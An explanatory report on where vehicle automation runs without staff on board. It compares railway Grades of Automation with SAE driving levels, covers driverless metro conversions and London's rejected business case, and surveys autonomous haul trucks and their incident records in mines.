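# Where full autonomy is deployed and where humans stay on board

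## What does "full autonomy" mean on a railway, a road or a closed site?

Automated vehicles are trains, trucks and other machines in which equipment does some or all of the driving. Some have carried passengers for decades with nobody at the controls. Others can drive themselves for long stretches but still carry a driver, an attendant or an observer, who rides along but isn't responsible for the driving.

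The degree of autonomy varies across five sectors. New metro lines now routinely open with driverless trains, as one did in Sydney in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026). Many large open-pit mines routinely use haul trucks with empty cabs. Container terminals have automated some of their machines, mainly the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but keep people on much of the rest. Almost all mainline trains have a driver; the well-known exception is AutoHaul, an iron-ore railway in Western Australia. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) describes automated trucks on highways in ordinary Texas traffic, only some of them without a backup driver.

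Even in metros, lines that need no staff on board made up only 9 percent of the world's total length in 2023, according to a count by the transport association UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, cited in Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*. China is further along, with fully automatic lines making up just under 16 percent of its urban rail length in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026). The technology works and passengers accept it, but most trains and trucks still have somebody in them. Explaining why requires some care over what "full autonomy" means, because railway engineers and road engineers use different scales for it.

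### The railway scale

Railway engineers grade automation by who does each job. Their Grade of Automation (GoA) scale runs from GoA0, where a driver proceeds on sight, to GoA4, where the train needs no staff on board. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, Niels Brandenburger, a human-factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, sorts the jobs into four groups: safe movement, speed control, doors, and disruption. Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, divides them more finely in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) and lists separately the important job of watching the track for people and obstacles.

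| Job | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement (route, distance between trains, speed limit) | Mostly the driver | Signalling, with the driver keeping to the speed limit under partial supervision | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |
| Speed control (accelerating, braking) | Driver | Driver | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |
| Watching the track ahead | Driver | Driver | Driver | Equipment | Equipment |
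| Doors and safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff, with some equipment | Attendant or equipment | Equipment |
| Disruption and emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Attendant | Equipment and control-centre staff |

Authorities differ on whether staff or the train itself controls acceleration and braking at GoA2. The Office of Rail and Road assigns both to staff. In EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), which a group of European railways drew up for mainline use, a GoA2 train drives and stops itself once the driver has started it. This second usage is more common.

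The driver's role changes most between GoA2 and GoA3. A GoA2 driver might not touch the throttle between stations but has to stay at the front window, because nothing else monitors the track ahead. Once equipment takes over that job, or a fence and platform doors make it mostly unnecessary, the remaining member of staff can leave the cab and see to the doors. GoA4 removes this attendant too. A footnote in EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) defines the grade by the absence of staff competent to operate the train, so a cleaner or a ticket inspector can ride on a GoA4 train without changing its grade.

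A train's grade can change. If a member of staff starts driving a GoA4 train, EUG immediately reclassifies it as GoA2 if automatic driving is still available, or GoA1 if it is not. The same train can also run at different grades on different parts of a line, depending on what both the train and the track can support.

### One layer drives, another enforces the limits

Two separate systems underlie the table. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train if it exceeds its permitted speed or distance, whether a person or a machine is driving. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, which includes accelerating, coasting, braking and stopping at the right point on the platform. On European main lines, the ATP system is the European Train Control System (ETCS), and ATO can drive only where ETCS is protecting the train.

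If the ATO software miscalculates and keeps accelerating towards the end of the track that the signalling has cleared for the train, ETCS, which supervises that limit independently, applies the brakes. EUG can therefore say that ATO "is not a safety critical system" and assign every safety requirement elsewhere. This makes driving easier to automate, because engineers can improve or replace the driving software without having to prove again that trains will not collide.

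But the protection covers only what the signalling can detect. ATP keeps a train back from the one in front, but it does not react to a trespasser, a fallen tree or a coat caught in a door. At GoA1 and GoA2, EUG makes the driver responsible for preventing collisions with people and obstacles. At GoA3 and GoA4, it assigns that job to ATO and unspecified "external systems", and it includes the requirements for those two grades only for information. As of December 2023, the European railways had agreed mainline requirements only for GoA1 and GoA2.

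A truck on a public highway has no equivalent of automatic train protection (ATP). Nobody keeps other vehicles off its stretch of road, so the system that drives the truck must also avoid collisions. A closed site falls somewhere between a railway and a public road, because one organisation controls entry and sets the traffic rules. A mine operator, for example, can decide which vehicles have priority and keep outside traffic off the haul road.

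### The road scale, and why Level 4 needs a domain

The usual scale for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed, a Level 2 system does both, and in either case the driver watches the road and corrects the machine. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, including watching the road, but a person must be ready to take over a few seconds after an alert. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, because the system also performs the fallback, which means reaching a safe state, such as a stop on the shoulder, when it can no longer continue. A Level 5 system does the same without restrictions on place, weather or time of day.

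A system at Levels 1 to 4 is limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it may operate. These can include route, speed, weather and surrounding traffic. SAE International gives the example of a truck that collects parts at a fenced seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by one prescribed route and only in daylight.

Without the ODD, "Level 4" is almost no guide to how capable a vehicle is. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but they follow a fixed course, sheltered from weather and traffic. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and rain is much harder to build. SAE International therefore treats the levels as a way to describe how driving is divided between human and system, not as a ranking, and says both the level and the ODD are needed for accuracy. A company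 that announces a Level 4 truck has disclosed who handles a breakdown, but not on which roads, at what hours and in what weather the truck can drive itself.

A vehicle's automation level does not show whether someone is in the cab. The level is based on what the manufacturer intends the finished feature to do, because no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A truck with a Level 4 system under test is still Level 4 when a safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The railway scale is more informative here because it is based directly on staffing, and because a metro line makes up most of the ODD, since the track fixes the route and the operator controls the traffic.

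### When normal operation stops

A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society considers what counts as a safe stop when a vehicle hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The vehicle can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in a live lane with its flashers on. Under SAE International's definition, that can qualify as a "minimal risk condition" because it is the best the damaged system can do. The post objects that any system able to stop at all would then be Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. It proposes requiring the vehicle to leave the active lane unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the automated driving system, makes that impossible. A system that doesn't meet this requirement has failed, even if stopping was still the right thing to do. The objection seems sound, because a standard that every system meets by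 definition is useless to a regulator, and a loaded truck stopped in a highway lane is not safe in any ordinary sense.

Stopping safely is easier for a train at first, because the signalling keeps the next train away. The harder problem comes afterwards, when several hundred passengers can be stranded between stations with no staff on board. The Office of Rail and Road wants a plan for this prepared in advance. Either the train continues in a restricted mode, or the operator makes the track safe so that staff can reach it. The evacuation plan has to be at least as effective as having staff on the train.

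Degraded mode is railway engineers' term for operation after a fault or disruption has removed some of the normal safeguards. Brandenburger thinks most of the remaining difficulty lies there. He compares routine driving under full ATP to the first 70 or 80 percent of a task, the part that goes well, and attributes the rest to problems such as missing ATP coverage, poor position data, faults that are hard to diagnose and sports fans forcing the doors. The percentages are illustrative, not measured. He argues that people will stay essential to mainline operation, but mostly in a remote control room, where they step in when the automation reaches its limits and alerts them. His argument therefore supports keeping humans involved much more strongly than it supports keeping one on the train.

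An operator who wants to remove staff has to make a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated domain. The Office of Rail and Road says that where equipment replaces a person, safety should be at least as good as the person achieved. This is harder than it looks, because drivers also do things that aren't listed as driving functions, such as noticing damaged track and worsening weather, and dealing with passengers who misbehave. The regulator asks operators to consider how they might cover these tasks by other means, such as cameras at critical locations.

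### Three meanings of "driverless"

In everyday use "driverless" runs together three claims which can be true separately.

In its mildest sense, "full autonomy" means that nobody is driving. Tianjin's Line 8 opened in November 2026 as a GoA4 line, the highest grade of automation. Xinhua's *Tianjin Metro Line 8 and its extension line officially start initial operation* (2026) shows a staff member in the driver's cab, monitoring the train as it drove itself. A photograph from opening day cannot show whether the practice will last, but it does show that a GoA4 train can run with someone in the cab.

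A vehicle with nobody on board may or may not be driving itself. An automated haul truck in a mine drives itself with an empty cab, while a controller elsewhere follows it on a screen. But a person may also be steering a vehicle with an empty cab over a radio link. SAE International calls this remote driving, does not count it as automation, and discourages the word "unmanned" because it doesn't distinguish remote driving from automation.

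The strongest claim of full autonomy, that nobody is supervising the vehicle, is also the rarest. SAE International gives the example of a car that its owner sends to find a space in a parking facility and calls back after shopping. Most commercial fleets employ remote supervisors, who monitor or assist one or more vehicles from elsewhere. Some step in only when a vehicle reports a problem. For example, they may check through its cameras that an object in the lane is an empty bag, then instruct it to proceed. The controllers of an unattended British metro would have more to do, because removing staff from a train moves much of the human work elsewhere. Under the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, they must be able to speak to every carriage, and an emergency alarm brings up the relevant camera on their screens. If obstacle detection has stopped a train, it stays put until an authorised person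 has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to go on.

"Unattended operation" is a better term than "full autonomy" for a vehicle in service with no staff on board, because it does not specify how many people monitor the vehicle remotely.

### What might explain who stays on board

The possible explanations fall into three groups. The first is the environment, meaning who and what can enter the vehicle's path and how predictable they are. The second is liability, or who pays when an automated vehicle hurts someone or destroys something. The third is institutions, which includes regulators, unions, customers and the assets a company already owns, such as tunnels, trains and cranes that can be used for decades more.

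The enclosed airport shuttle strongly suggests that the environment helps determine whether a system can run without staff, but some systems keep a person on board in a similar environment. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with trains designed to be capable of running unattended, yet the Office of Rail and Road still nominally classes it as GoA3, the grade with an attendant. Neither the track nor the system's basic capability explains why the attendant is there.

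Trucks allow a similar comparison between states. The developer Aurora launched its second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). In California, the company was only then getting permission to test. It was among the first firms to receive approval for heavy trucks there, while the Teamsters union was suing the state's motor vehicle department over the new rules (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). The differences between California and Texas highways are too small to explain that gap.

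Liability is harder to isolate because it often works through the other two. Brandenburger warns against arrangements in which the machine performs the task and a human is legally responsible for it. Someone who stays on board mainly to answer for an accident would be in that position. SAE International acknowledges in a footnote that a manufacturer may limit an ODD for reasons of revenue or risk management unrelated to what the technology can do. If a truck never leaves one stretch of highway, it may be unable to drive elsewhere, or its maker may not want to be liable for accidents there.

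The environment is also partly a choice, because somebody has to decide to buy the platform doors, fences and intrusion alarms that turn an open railway into something close to a closed site. On a new metro line they are part of the construction budget, but on an old one the operator has to fit them around stations and trains already in service.

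## Why can metros run with no staff on board?

A metro already provides much of what an automated vehicle needs. Its trains run on their own track, with no level crossings or other traffic, and one organisation controls them all. To run a train with no staff on board (GoA4), the operator still has to replace everything the driver does besides driving.

### What replaces the driver

Most GoA4 lines keep trains apart with communications-based train control (CBTC), in which each train continuously reports its position by radio. Computers work out how far each train can go while staying a safe distance behind the one ahead, and send it that limit for ATO and ATP to follow. Older signalling detects only that a train is somewhere in a fixed section of track, so trains have to keep further apart. CBTC controlled 72 percent of the length of automated metro lines at the end of 2018, according to UITP's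 *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020). Many lines with drivers also use CBTC, so it is not enough on its own to run trains without a driver.

Watching the track is harder to automate, and most metros avoid the problem by keeping people off it. In the same count, 77 percent of stations on automated lines had platform doors, which are barriers along the platform edge that open only when a train is standing behind them. The other stations mostly rely on sensors that stop approaching trains when something falls onto the track. UITP's *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) reports that experienced operators prefer doors because they prevent intrusions instead of detecting them, and don't cause false alarms.

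Platform doors make each stop 4 to 15 seconds longer, according to *Operational Impacts of Platform Doors in Metros* (Barron, Canavan and colleagues, 2018), which used data from 33 metros. The larger doors take time to open and close, and passengers have further to walk. On a line with 25 stops, this adds about two to six minutes to a full trip. Barron and colleagues still concluded that the doors help a metro overall, largely because they prevent accidents that also cause delays.

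Platform doors don't protect the track between stations. Britain's Office of Rail and Road expects trains to detect obstacles there where this is necessary for safety and reasonably practicable. It expects faster trains to detect obstacles from further away, so that they can brake in time. Opening an authorised entrance to the track must alert the control centre. If controllers know or have good reason to suspect that somebody is on the track, unattended trains may not continue running there. Unattended trains normally must also stop running where maintenance workers need to be near them. These rules make automated driving much easier than on a road, because the operator can respond to an unpredictable person by stopping the service.

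On an unattended train, a list of conditions replaces the driver's judgement about whether it is safe to leave a platform. The train can't open its doors until it has stopped in the right place with the brakes on. It can't leave until equipment has confirmed that every train door and platform door is closed, locked and clear, that nobody is trapped between the two sets of doors, and that no emergency alarm is active. If something blocks a door, the doors reopen and try to close again. After a set number of attempts, they stay open and an alarm sounds in the control room. An authorised person there must then clear the train to leave, as after an obstacle alert.

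The response to a passenger alarm depends on where the train is. A train standing at a platform stays there, and one still partly alongside the platform stops. Between stations, the controllers direct the train to the next place where help can reach it, usually a station. A driver might make the same choice, but for an unattended train the railway has to decide in advance.

Equipment also has to detect faults that a driver would feel or hear. The Office of Rail and Road expects an unattended train to detect its own derailment, brake, and alert controllers so that other trains can stop. The system must also detect slippery rails. When a train reports a safety-critical fault, controllers decide whether to stop it immediately or withdraw it at the next opportunity. Operators still need people who can drive, because if a train can't continue, somebody has to board it and drive it slowly from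 a console, drive it remotely with a clear view of the track, or bring another train to collect it.

Evacuation has similar requirements. If passengers force a door open between stations, the train must make an emergency stop, controllers must receive an alert, and the system must cut the electricity supply. After a power failure, the intercom must keep working for as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last. To get out of a tunnel, passengers also need a safe place to walk and staff who can reach them.

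Drivers also do routine tasks that are easy to overlook. The driver of the first train of the day, for example, checks that the line is clear. If unattended service has been suspended for more than 24 hours, the Office of Rail and Road requires a train to cover the whole line before unattended trains carry passengers again. If that train is itself unattended, it runs empty and slowly enough to stop before hitting anything. A person or a system must also check that every passenger has left before a train goes to the depot.

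Roving staff, who move between trains and stations, do most of the work with passengers. UITP describes operators planning rosters around how quickly someone can reach an incident, instead of assigning one employee to each train. These staff may help passengers, reset an escalator and deal with a blocked platform door.

### The Kanazawa accident

In a 2019 account of the benefits of full automation, UITP, a trade association that promotes metros, said that fully automated metros had gone more than 35 years without a fatality. That claim covers only deaths. A few months earlier, one of the most serious accidents on an unattended urban railway had injured more than a dozen people in Yokohama, Japan.

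On 1 June 2019, a train leaving the Shin-Sugita terminus on the city's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction, travelled about 25 metres and hit the buffers. A wire carrying the command to change direction had broken, so the motor controls kept the setting from the previous trip. The operator resumed service with drivers three days later. It restored unattended running at the end of August, after modifying the trains to stop if the direction signal was lost.

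A driver would probably have noticed within a second or two that the train was moving backwards, even without knowing why. The automated equipment caught only the faults its designers had anticipated, and they had let it treat a missing signal as an instruction to carry on as before. Railway signalling normally treats a missing signal as an instruction to stop. The British guidance applies this principle by requiring positive confirmation from the train that it is safe to move. But this helps only if the confirmation depends on the part that has failed. In Yokohama, a check of the motor controls would have revealed the broken wire, but a check that the computer had ordered a change of direction would not.

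### How much of the world's metro network is automated

UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 km of GoA4 lines in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11 percent of the world's metro length. The 9 percent given in the previous section, from UITP and Roland Berger, is for the same year but is based on 1,686 km. The counts probably differ because the larger one includes monorails, people movers and some light rail. Riyadh has since added 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025), bringing the larger count above 2,450 km even without other new lines.

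Automated metro lines have grown fast, but more slowly than the industry predicted. At the end of 2018 there were 1,026 km, and UITP expected the length to triple by 2023, but it slightly more than doubled. That shortfall is a reason for some caution about the more recent forecast in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, which relies on about 50 projects with a combined length of 1,751 km.

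Nearly all metro lines that run with no staff on board were built that way. In its 2018 count, UITP named only two successful conversions, in Nuremberg and on line 1 in Paris. It expected conversions to make up less than 7 percent of growth over the following decade, all of them in Europe. UITP attributed the low share to the difficulty of automating a line while it stays open, and added that replacing the signalling on a working line is very hard even if the driver stays. It still expected more conversions, because over 140 metro lines from the 1970s and 1980s were approaching the age at which operators replace major equipment. Paris has since converted line 4. Madrid is automating line 6, according to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, and Sydney planned to open its converted Bankstown line in 2026, according to Rail Express' *A once in a lifetime project*.

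These figures overstate how many trains run without staff, because UITP's definition in 2018 covered lines "designed for operation without staff on board". Some operators of GoA4 lines put an attendant on every train anyway, for example to provide customer service, a practice that Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* calls "Attended GoA4".

### What operators save

The most useful evidence on staffing comes from Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*. They sent questionnaires to metros in two international benchmarking groups, interviewed staff, and analysed data from 23 lines. To compare lines of different sizes, they calculated the number of staff relative to the number of trains and stations.

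Unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30 to 70 percent, with smaller reductions on lines that kept staff in their stations. Wage savings also depended on whether the remaining employees earned more, as they might if they had to handle faults as well as help passengers. Seven metros had experience of the capital costs, which were higher for lines capable of unattended operation. Two of them estimated an annual return on the extra investment (internal rate of return) of 10 to 15 percent.

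The staffing result is plausible, but it does not show that an average metro would save this much by removing its drivers. The metros supplied the data themselves, and those that had chosen automation probably had good reasons to expect it to pay. Many automated lines are also newer than the lines they are compared with, and a new line may need fewer people for other reasons. The rate of return is even weaker evidence because it comes from two operators' own estimates. Cohen and colleagues said that a proper statistical analysis would have to wait for larger data sets.

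They also found benefits that don't depend on wages. Automated lines ran as many as 42 trains an hour, and the limited data suggested that they were more reliable. During the pandemic, Paris cut off-peak service by up to half on parts of its network but ran automated lines 1 and 14 normally, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, the international arm of the Paris metro operator. An operator with enough trains can add service at short notice without finding a driver for each one.

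### How Paris and Nuremberg converted old lines

Nuremberg finished converting an existing metro line to driverless operation in 2009. During the changeover, automatic trains shared tracks with trains that still had drivers. The city installed sensors to detect people on the track instead of adding platform doors, so the doors are not strictly necessary, even on an old line.

Paris installed platform doors on line 1 and finished converting it in 2012. Work to automate line 4 began in 2016. From September 2022 to December 2023, line 4 carried passengers on trains with and without drivers while RATP tested the system in normal service. The project took more than seven years, although line 4 already had automatic driving at GoA2 when the project began.

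RATP Dev reports that peak-hour service on line 4 rose from 91 to 102 percent of the planned level, and that trespassing incidents fell to zero in 2024. The company sells its expertise in automated metros, so it benefits from presenting the project well. The fall in trespassing is due to the platform doors, which a line with drivers could also have. In the same publication, Fatima Arroyo-Arroyo, a transport specialist at the World Bank, attributes passengers' high satisfaction with automated lines to a wider package of modern stations, platform doors and reliability.

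A large network can find other work for drivers whose jobs disappear. RATP Dev recommends telling them what they will do next before the project begins. Some can become supervisors, transfer to other lines, or move into maintenance and customer service, while those near the end of their careers can retire. Reassigning drivers makes conversion easier to accept but delays the savings, because the operator still employs many of them.

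### Why London kept its drivers

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, prepared a business case for driverless trains in August 2020, while negotiating emergency funding with the government. The document was leaked to the drivers' union Aslef that October. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reported that converting the whole network to GoA4 would cost more than £7 billion. Savings and extra revenue would reduce the net cost to £5.6 billion, but no line would recover its costs over the life of the equipment.

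Much of the difference between London and Paris is physical. Hawkins, in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, summarises the business case's comparison. Paris line 1 has shallow two-track tunnels, short distances between stations and mostly straight platforms, and a reported payback period of 15 years. London's deep lines have narrow single-track tunnels without walkways, and some stations are far apart. Many platforms are curved or at the wrong height, which leaves large gaps between train and platform. TfL's planners considered level boarding, platform doors and mechanical gap fillers essential for driverless operation. Platform doors would not work where trains of different types share a platform, as they do on several outer branches.

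The missing walkways matter most in an evacuation. London's deputy mayor for transport, Seb Dance, told the city's assembly that driverless trains on the deep lines would need walkways and emergency access points, which he called "an entire tunnel widening project" (Barnet Post, *TfL rejects driverless trains*, 2022). The 2020 planners' cheaper alternative was to keep an attendant on each train to help passengers and deal with problems. Attendants would need fewer qualifications than drivers, but employing them would cancel most of the staff savings.

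A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for the savings to cover the investment. Spreading £7 billion over 30 years at an interest rate of 3.5 percent gives an annual cost of

£7 billion × 0.035 / (1 − 1.035⁻³⁰) ≈ £380 million.

If the Underground had 3,500 drivers, each costing £80,000 a year including pension and payroll taxes, removing them all without replacement would save £280 million a year. The driver count and cost per driver are round assumptions, not figures from the business case. The saving would be £100 million a year short of breaking even, which would require each driver to cost about £109,000. If attendants replaced the drivers at three-quarters of the cost, the saving would fall to £70 million, less than a fifth of what is needed.

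| Annual amount | £ million |
|---|---|
| Repaying £7 billion over 30 years at 3.5% | 380 |
| Saving with no drivers and no attendants (assumed pay and numbers) | 280 |
| Saving with attendants at three-quarters of a driver's cost | 70 |

The result depends on how long the investment lasts. Spread over 60 years, the annual cost falls to about £280 million, equal to the entire assumed wage bill. Wider tunnels might last that long, but trains, signalling and platform doors would not. The calculation also leaves out maintenance. UITP argues that automated lines don't necessarily cost more to maintain, because better diagnostics and fewer parts on the track offset the cost of track protection and more highly skilled technicians. London would be adding platform doors and gap fillers to old stations, so its maintenance costs seem more likely to rise.

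Extra revenue and better service could still justify the expense, but most of these benefits don't require removing the driver. Hawkins notes that London could install platform doors and level boarding without driverless trains, and that the largest gain from upgrading a line comes from conventional automatic driving at GoA2. The planners expected full automation to slow the service, because trains would wait at each stop for doors and gap fillers to move. UITP, by contrast, claims that automation can increase average speeds by up to 10 percent. Both can be true, because a line without automatic driving has much more to gain than one that already has it.

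The business case was stronger for lines already due for new trains and signalling. The Waterloo & City line has only four platforms and five trains, and converting it would bring large benefits to passengers, but the financial return was still negative. In November 2024, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, said that work on driverless trains should not continue because they "would cost billions of pounds on each line", according to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*. He added that the most practical time to convert a line would be during an upgrade that also included new trains, signalling and platform doors.

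The business case also helps explain why the Docklands Light Railway still carries attendants. Its trains can use open platforms, without the protection a new unattended line would normally have, because the railway has kept the right to operate under its original 1980s arrangements. It also has straight platforms with level access and far fewer passengers than the Underground. At busy times, attendants now work from the front of the train to manage the risks of crowding.

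The financial case for converting an old railway can be much stronger than London's. A report for the Danish Ministry of Transport forecast that converting Copenhagen's suburban S-bane to driverless operation would pay for itself, even with future savings discounted at 4 percent a year. But Copenhagen was already replacing the railway's signalling under a separate programme, which needed only minor adjustments for driverless trains, so the conversion did not include the cost of new signalling.

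## Why did driverless trucks take hold in mines first?

Driverless trucks took hold in mines first because a mining company controls the whole site, keeps the public out and can rebuild the roads to suit its trucks. In other ways, an open-pit mine looks harder to automate than a metro. It has no rails, its gravel roads turn slippery in the rain, and some of them last only a few weeks.

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu deployed the first driverless haul trucks in 2008 at Gabriela Mistral, a copper mine in Chile, according to NS Energy. The mining company Rio Tinto introduced them at an iron-ore mine in Western Australia in 2012, after testing five trucks for several years.

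### How an autonomous haulage system works

The trucks follow a digital map. Surveyors measure the mine's roads, and control-room staff use the measurements to draw lanes, intersections, loading points and dumping points. Each truck locates itself on the map by satellite positioning and drives only along lanes that staff have released for use.

Central software gives each truck a destination and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it, known as its permission line. Two driverless trucks can't hold the same stretch at once, which keeps them apart much as signalling does with trains.

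Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and other sensors on the truck detect obstacles that aren't on the map. The truck brakes if it detects something in its path, leaves its lane, or loses contact with the radio network. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's code of practice for this equipment, recommends that the system shut down to a safe condition when part of it fails. Even without communications, the system should be at least as safe as a mine with drivers.

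Stopping is a much better fallback in a mine than in a metro tunnel or on a highway. A stopped haul truck has no passengers to evacuate, and the software can hold other driverless trucks back until somebody recovers it, so the main drawback is the delay.

Driverless trucks share the mine with bulldozers, graders, water carts and pickups that people still drive. Each of these vehicles carries hardware that reports its position, and the software surrounds it with a "safety bubble" that driverless trucks must not enter. A screen in the cab shows the driver where the trucks are and where they are about to go. Fitting this hardware is a large part of converting a mine to driverless trucks. The mining company BHP planned to convert about 180 other pieces of equipment along with 41 haul trucks at its South Flank mine, according to S&P Global.

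If a vehicle without the equipment entered the area, only the trucks' own sensors would protect it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum therefore recommends controlled entry points and a protected perimeter. Even emergency crews should be briefed before they enter, and may need an escort.

### Mines already controlled their roads

Many of these controls are older than driverless trucks. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), which covers mines with and without driverless trucks, describes controls that a trucking company can't impose on a public highway. Mine operators must keep unauthorised people away from danger, using fences, gates or earth banks where necessary. They should escort vehicles that don't meet the site's entry rules and must discourage overtaking. In heavy rain or fog, they can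 lower speeds, close roads or stop all traffic.

Low speeds also help. At the same rate of braking, a truck travelling at 40 km/h stops in less than a sixth of the distance it would need at 100 km/h.

Mine routes are short and repetitive. Epiroc, the Swedish company that supplied the driverless system at Roy Hill, an iron-ore mine in Western Australia, reports in *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) that 78 trucks there had completed more than 1.2 million driverless trips and 7 million km by January 2026. That is about 15,000 trips per truck, averaging just under 6 km each. The operational design domain (ODD) can therefore be small, and engineers can correct a problem on one stretch of road knowing that the trucks will use it again within the hour.

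Automation still required changes to the mines, which needed radio coverage wherever the trucks went and roads with suitable surfaces, gradients and turning space. The 2015 code also suggests separate roads for light vehicles, such as pickups. These changes are easier in a mine than in a city because the mining company already builds and moves roads as it digs.

Getting permission was also simpler. Under Western Australia's 2015 code, a mine that wanted driverless trucks had to submit a plan to the state's mine safety regulator, covering the equipment, its interactions with people and its response to failures. The code predates the current safety law, but *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an entry in the government register ABLIS, still lists it as guidance. Liability is also simpler than on a public road because the people at risk mostly work for the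 mine or its contractors.

### How many trucks are driverless

The data company GlobalData counted 3,832 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier, according to Mining Technology. China had 2,090, up from 562, and accounted for 87 percent of the growth. Australia had 1,024, up from 927, followed by Canada with 344 and Chile with 208.

Mines have automated faster than predicted, whereas metros automated more slowly than the industry expected. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 1,070 driverless trucks in 2022 and a forecast of just over 1,800 by the end of 2025. GlobalData found more than twice the forecast number by July 2025. It now expects close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, which looks low given that the total grew by 1,752 in a single year.

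Some of the Chinese trucks may still carry drivers. *Australia*, Evans's feature on automated mining equipment, describes China's fleet as "autonomous or autonomous-ready", and an autonomous-ready truck isn't necessarily driverless. Roy Hill had at one stage converted all 78 of its trucks but allocated only 60 to autonomous work, according to Mining Magazine's *World's largest agnostic autonomous haulage project nears completion*.

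Companies announced larger numbers in 2026, but the companies count different things. Komatsu's figure comes from Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026). The trade magazine Skillings reported the figures for EACON, which fits its system to trucks of various makes, and Tonly, a Chinese truck maker. Pitts reported the figure for CiDi, a Chinese supplier of driverless systems, in the same magazine.

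| Company | Trucks | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Komatsu | 1,000 | Very large trucks commissioned since 2008 |
| EACON | More than 3,000 | Trucks delivered, including conversions |
| CiDi | More than 1,900 | Cumulative shipments by June 2026 |
| Tonly | 800 | Trucks in a delivery agreement |

None of these figures is a count of trucks now at work. A cumulative total includes trucks that have retired or haven't started work yet, and a truck built by one company and automated by another can appear twice. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) put CiDi's fleet at more than 1,700 vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China.

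### Collisions, wet roads and wrong maps

Western Australia's safety regulator publishes summaries of incidents to warn the rest of the industry. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found 53 that involved driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. The summaries are good evidence of how accidents happen but not of how often, because they cover only some incidents and don't give the hours the trucks worked.

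The most common type, with 18 cases, began when a person drove a vehicle into a truck's permission line. The truck braked each time, but the vehicles still collided in seven cases.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one of these collisions, which happened at night in August 2014. A controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that was on the digital map but not marked on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for monitoring the truck's path but wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the water cart but, at about 40 km/h, couldn't stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

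On railways, automatic train protection (ATP) also protects trains that have drivers, but at the mine nothing prevented the water cart from entering the truck's path. The mine relied on the drivers of staffed vehicles to read a screen correctly. In other incidents, drivers misread the screen or were looking at it when they should have been watching the road.

Drivers can also trust the trucks too much. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed within 10 metres of a driverless truck, which had braked to avoid it. The driver did not stop or report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect the driver was relying on the truck to stop, and point out that the same behaviour could be fatal if the truck lost its grip on the road.

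Ten of the 53 summaries involved trucks losing traction on wet roads. In July 2017, an empty truck slid on a downhill curve at 47 km/h and stopped against an earth bank. Workers had overwatered the ramp, and engineers found that the truck had "operated as designed". But braking hard during a slide may be the wrong response. Controllers can't judge the road surface from a distance, so they depend on people in the pit to tell them when to slow the trucks.

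Rain caused two driverless trucks to collide at BHP's Jimblebar mine in March 2019, but nobody was hurt because neither truck had anyone on board. An unloaded truck slid into the path of a loaded one, according to the regulator's account in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. BHP told AMSJ that the trucks' speeds were 27 km/h and 14 km/h (*Autonomous mining trucks collide at Jimblebar*).

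Other incidents began with a wrong instruction. At one mine, people in light vehicles had to lock an area electronically to keep driverless trucks out, and trucks drove in when somebody forgot. The system followed its instructions but could not detect that they were wrong. Many mining incidents follow a change in traffic management, according to the 2026 traffic code, so updating the map is as important to safety as the trucks' sensors.

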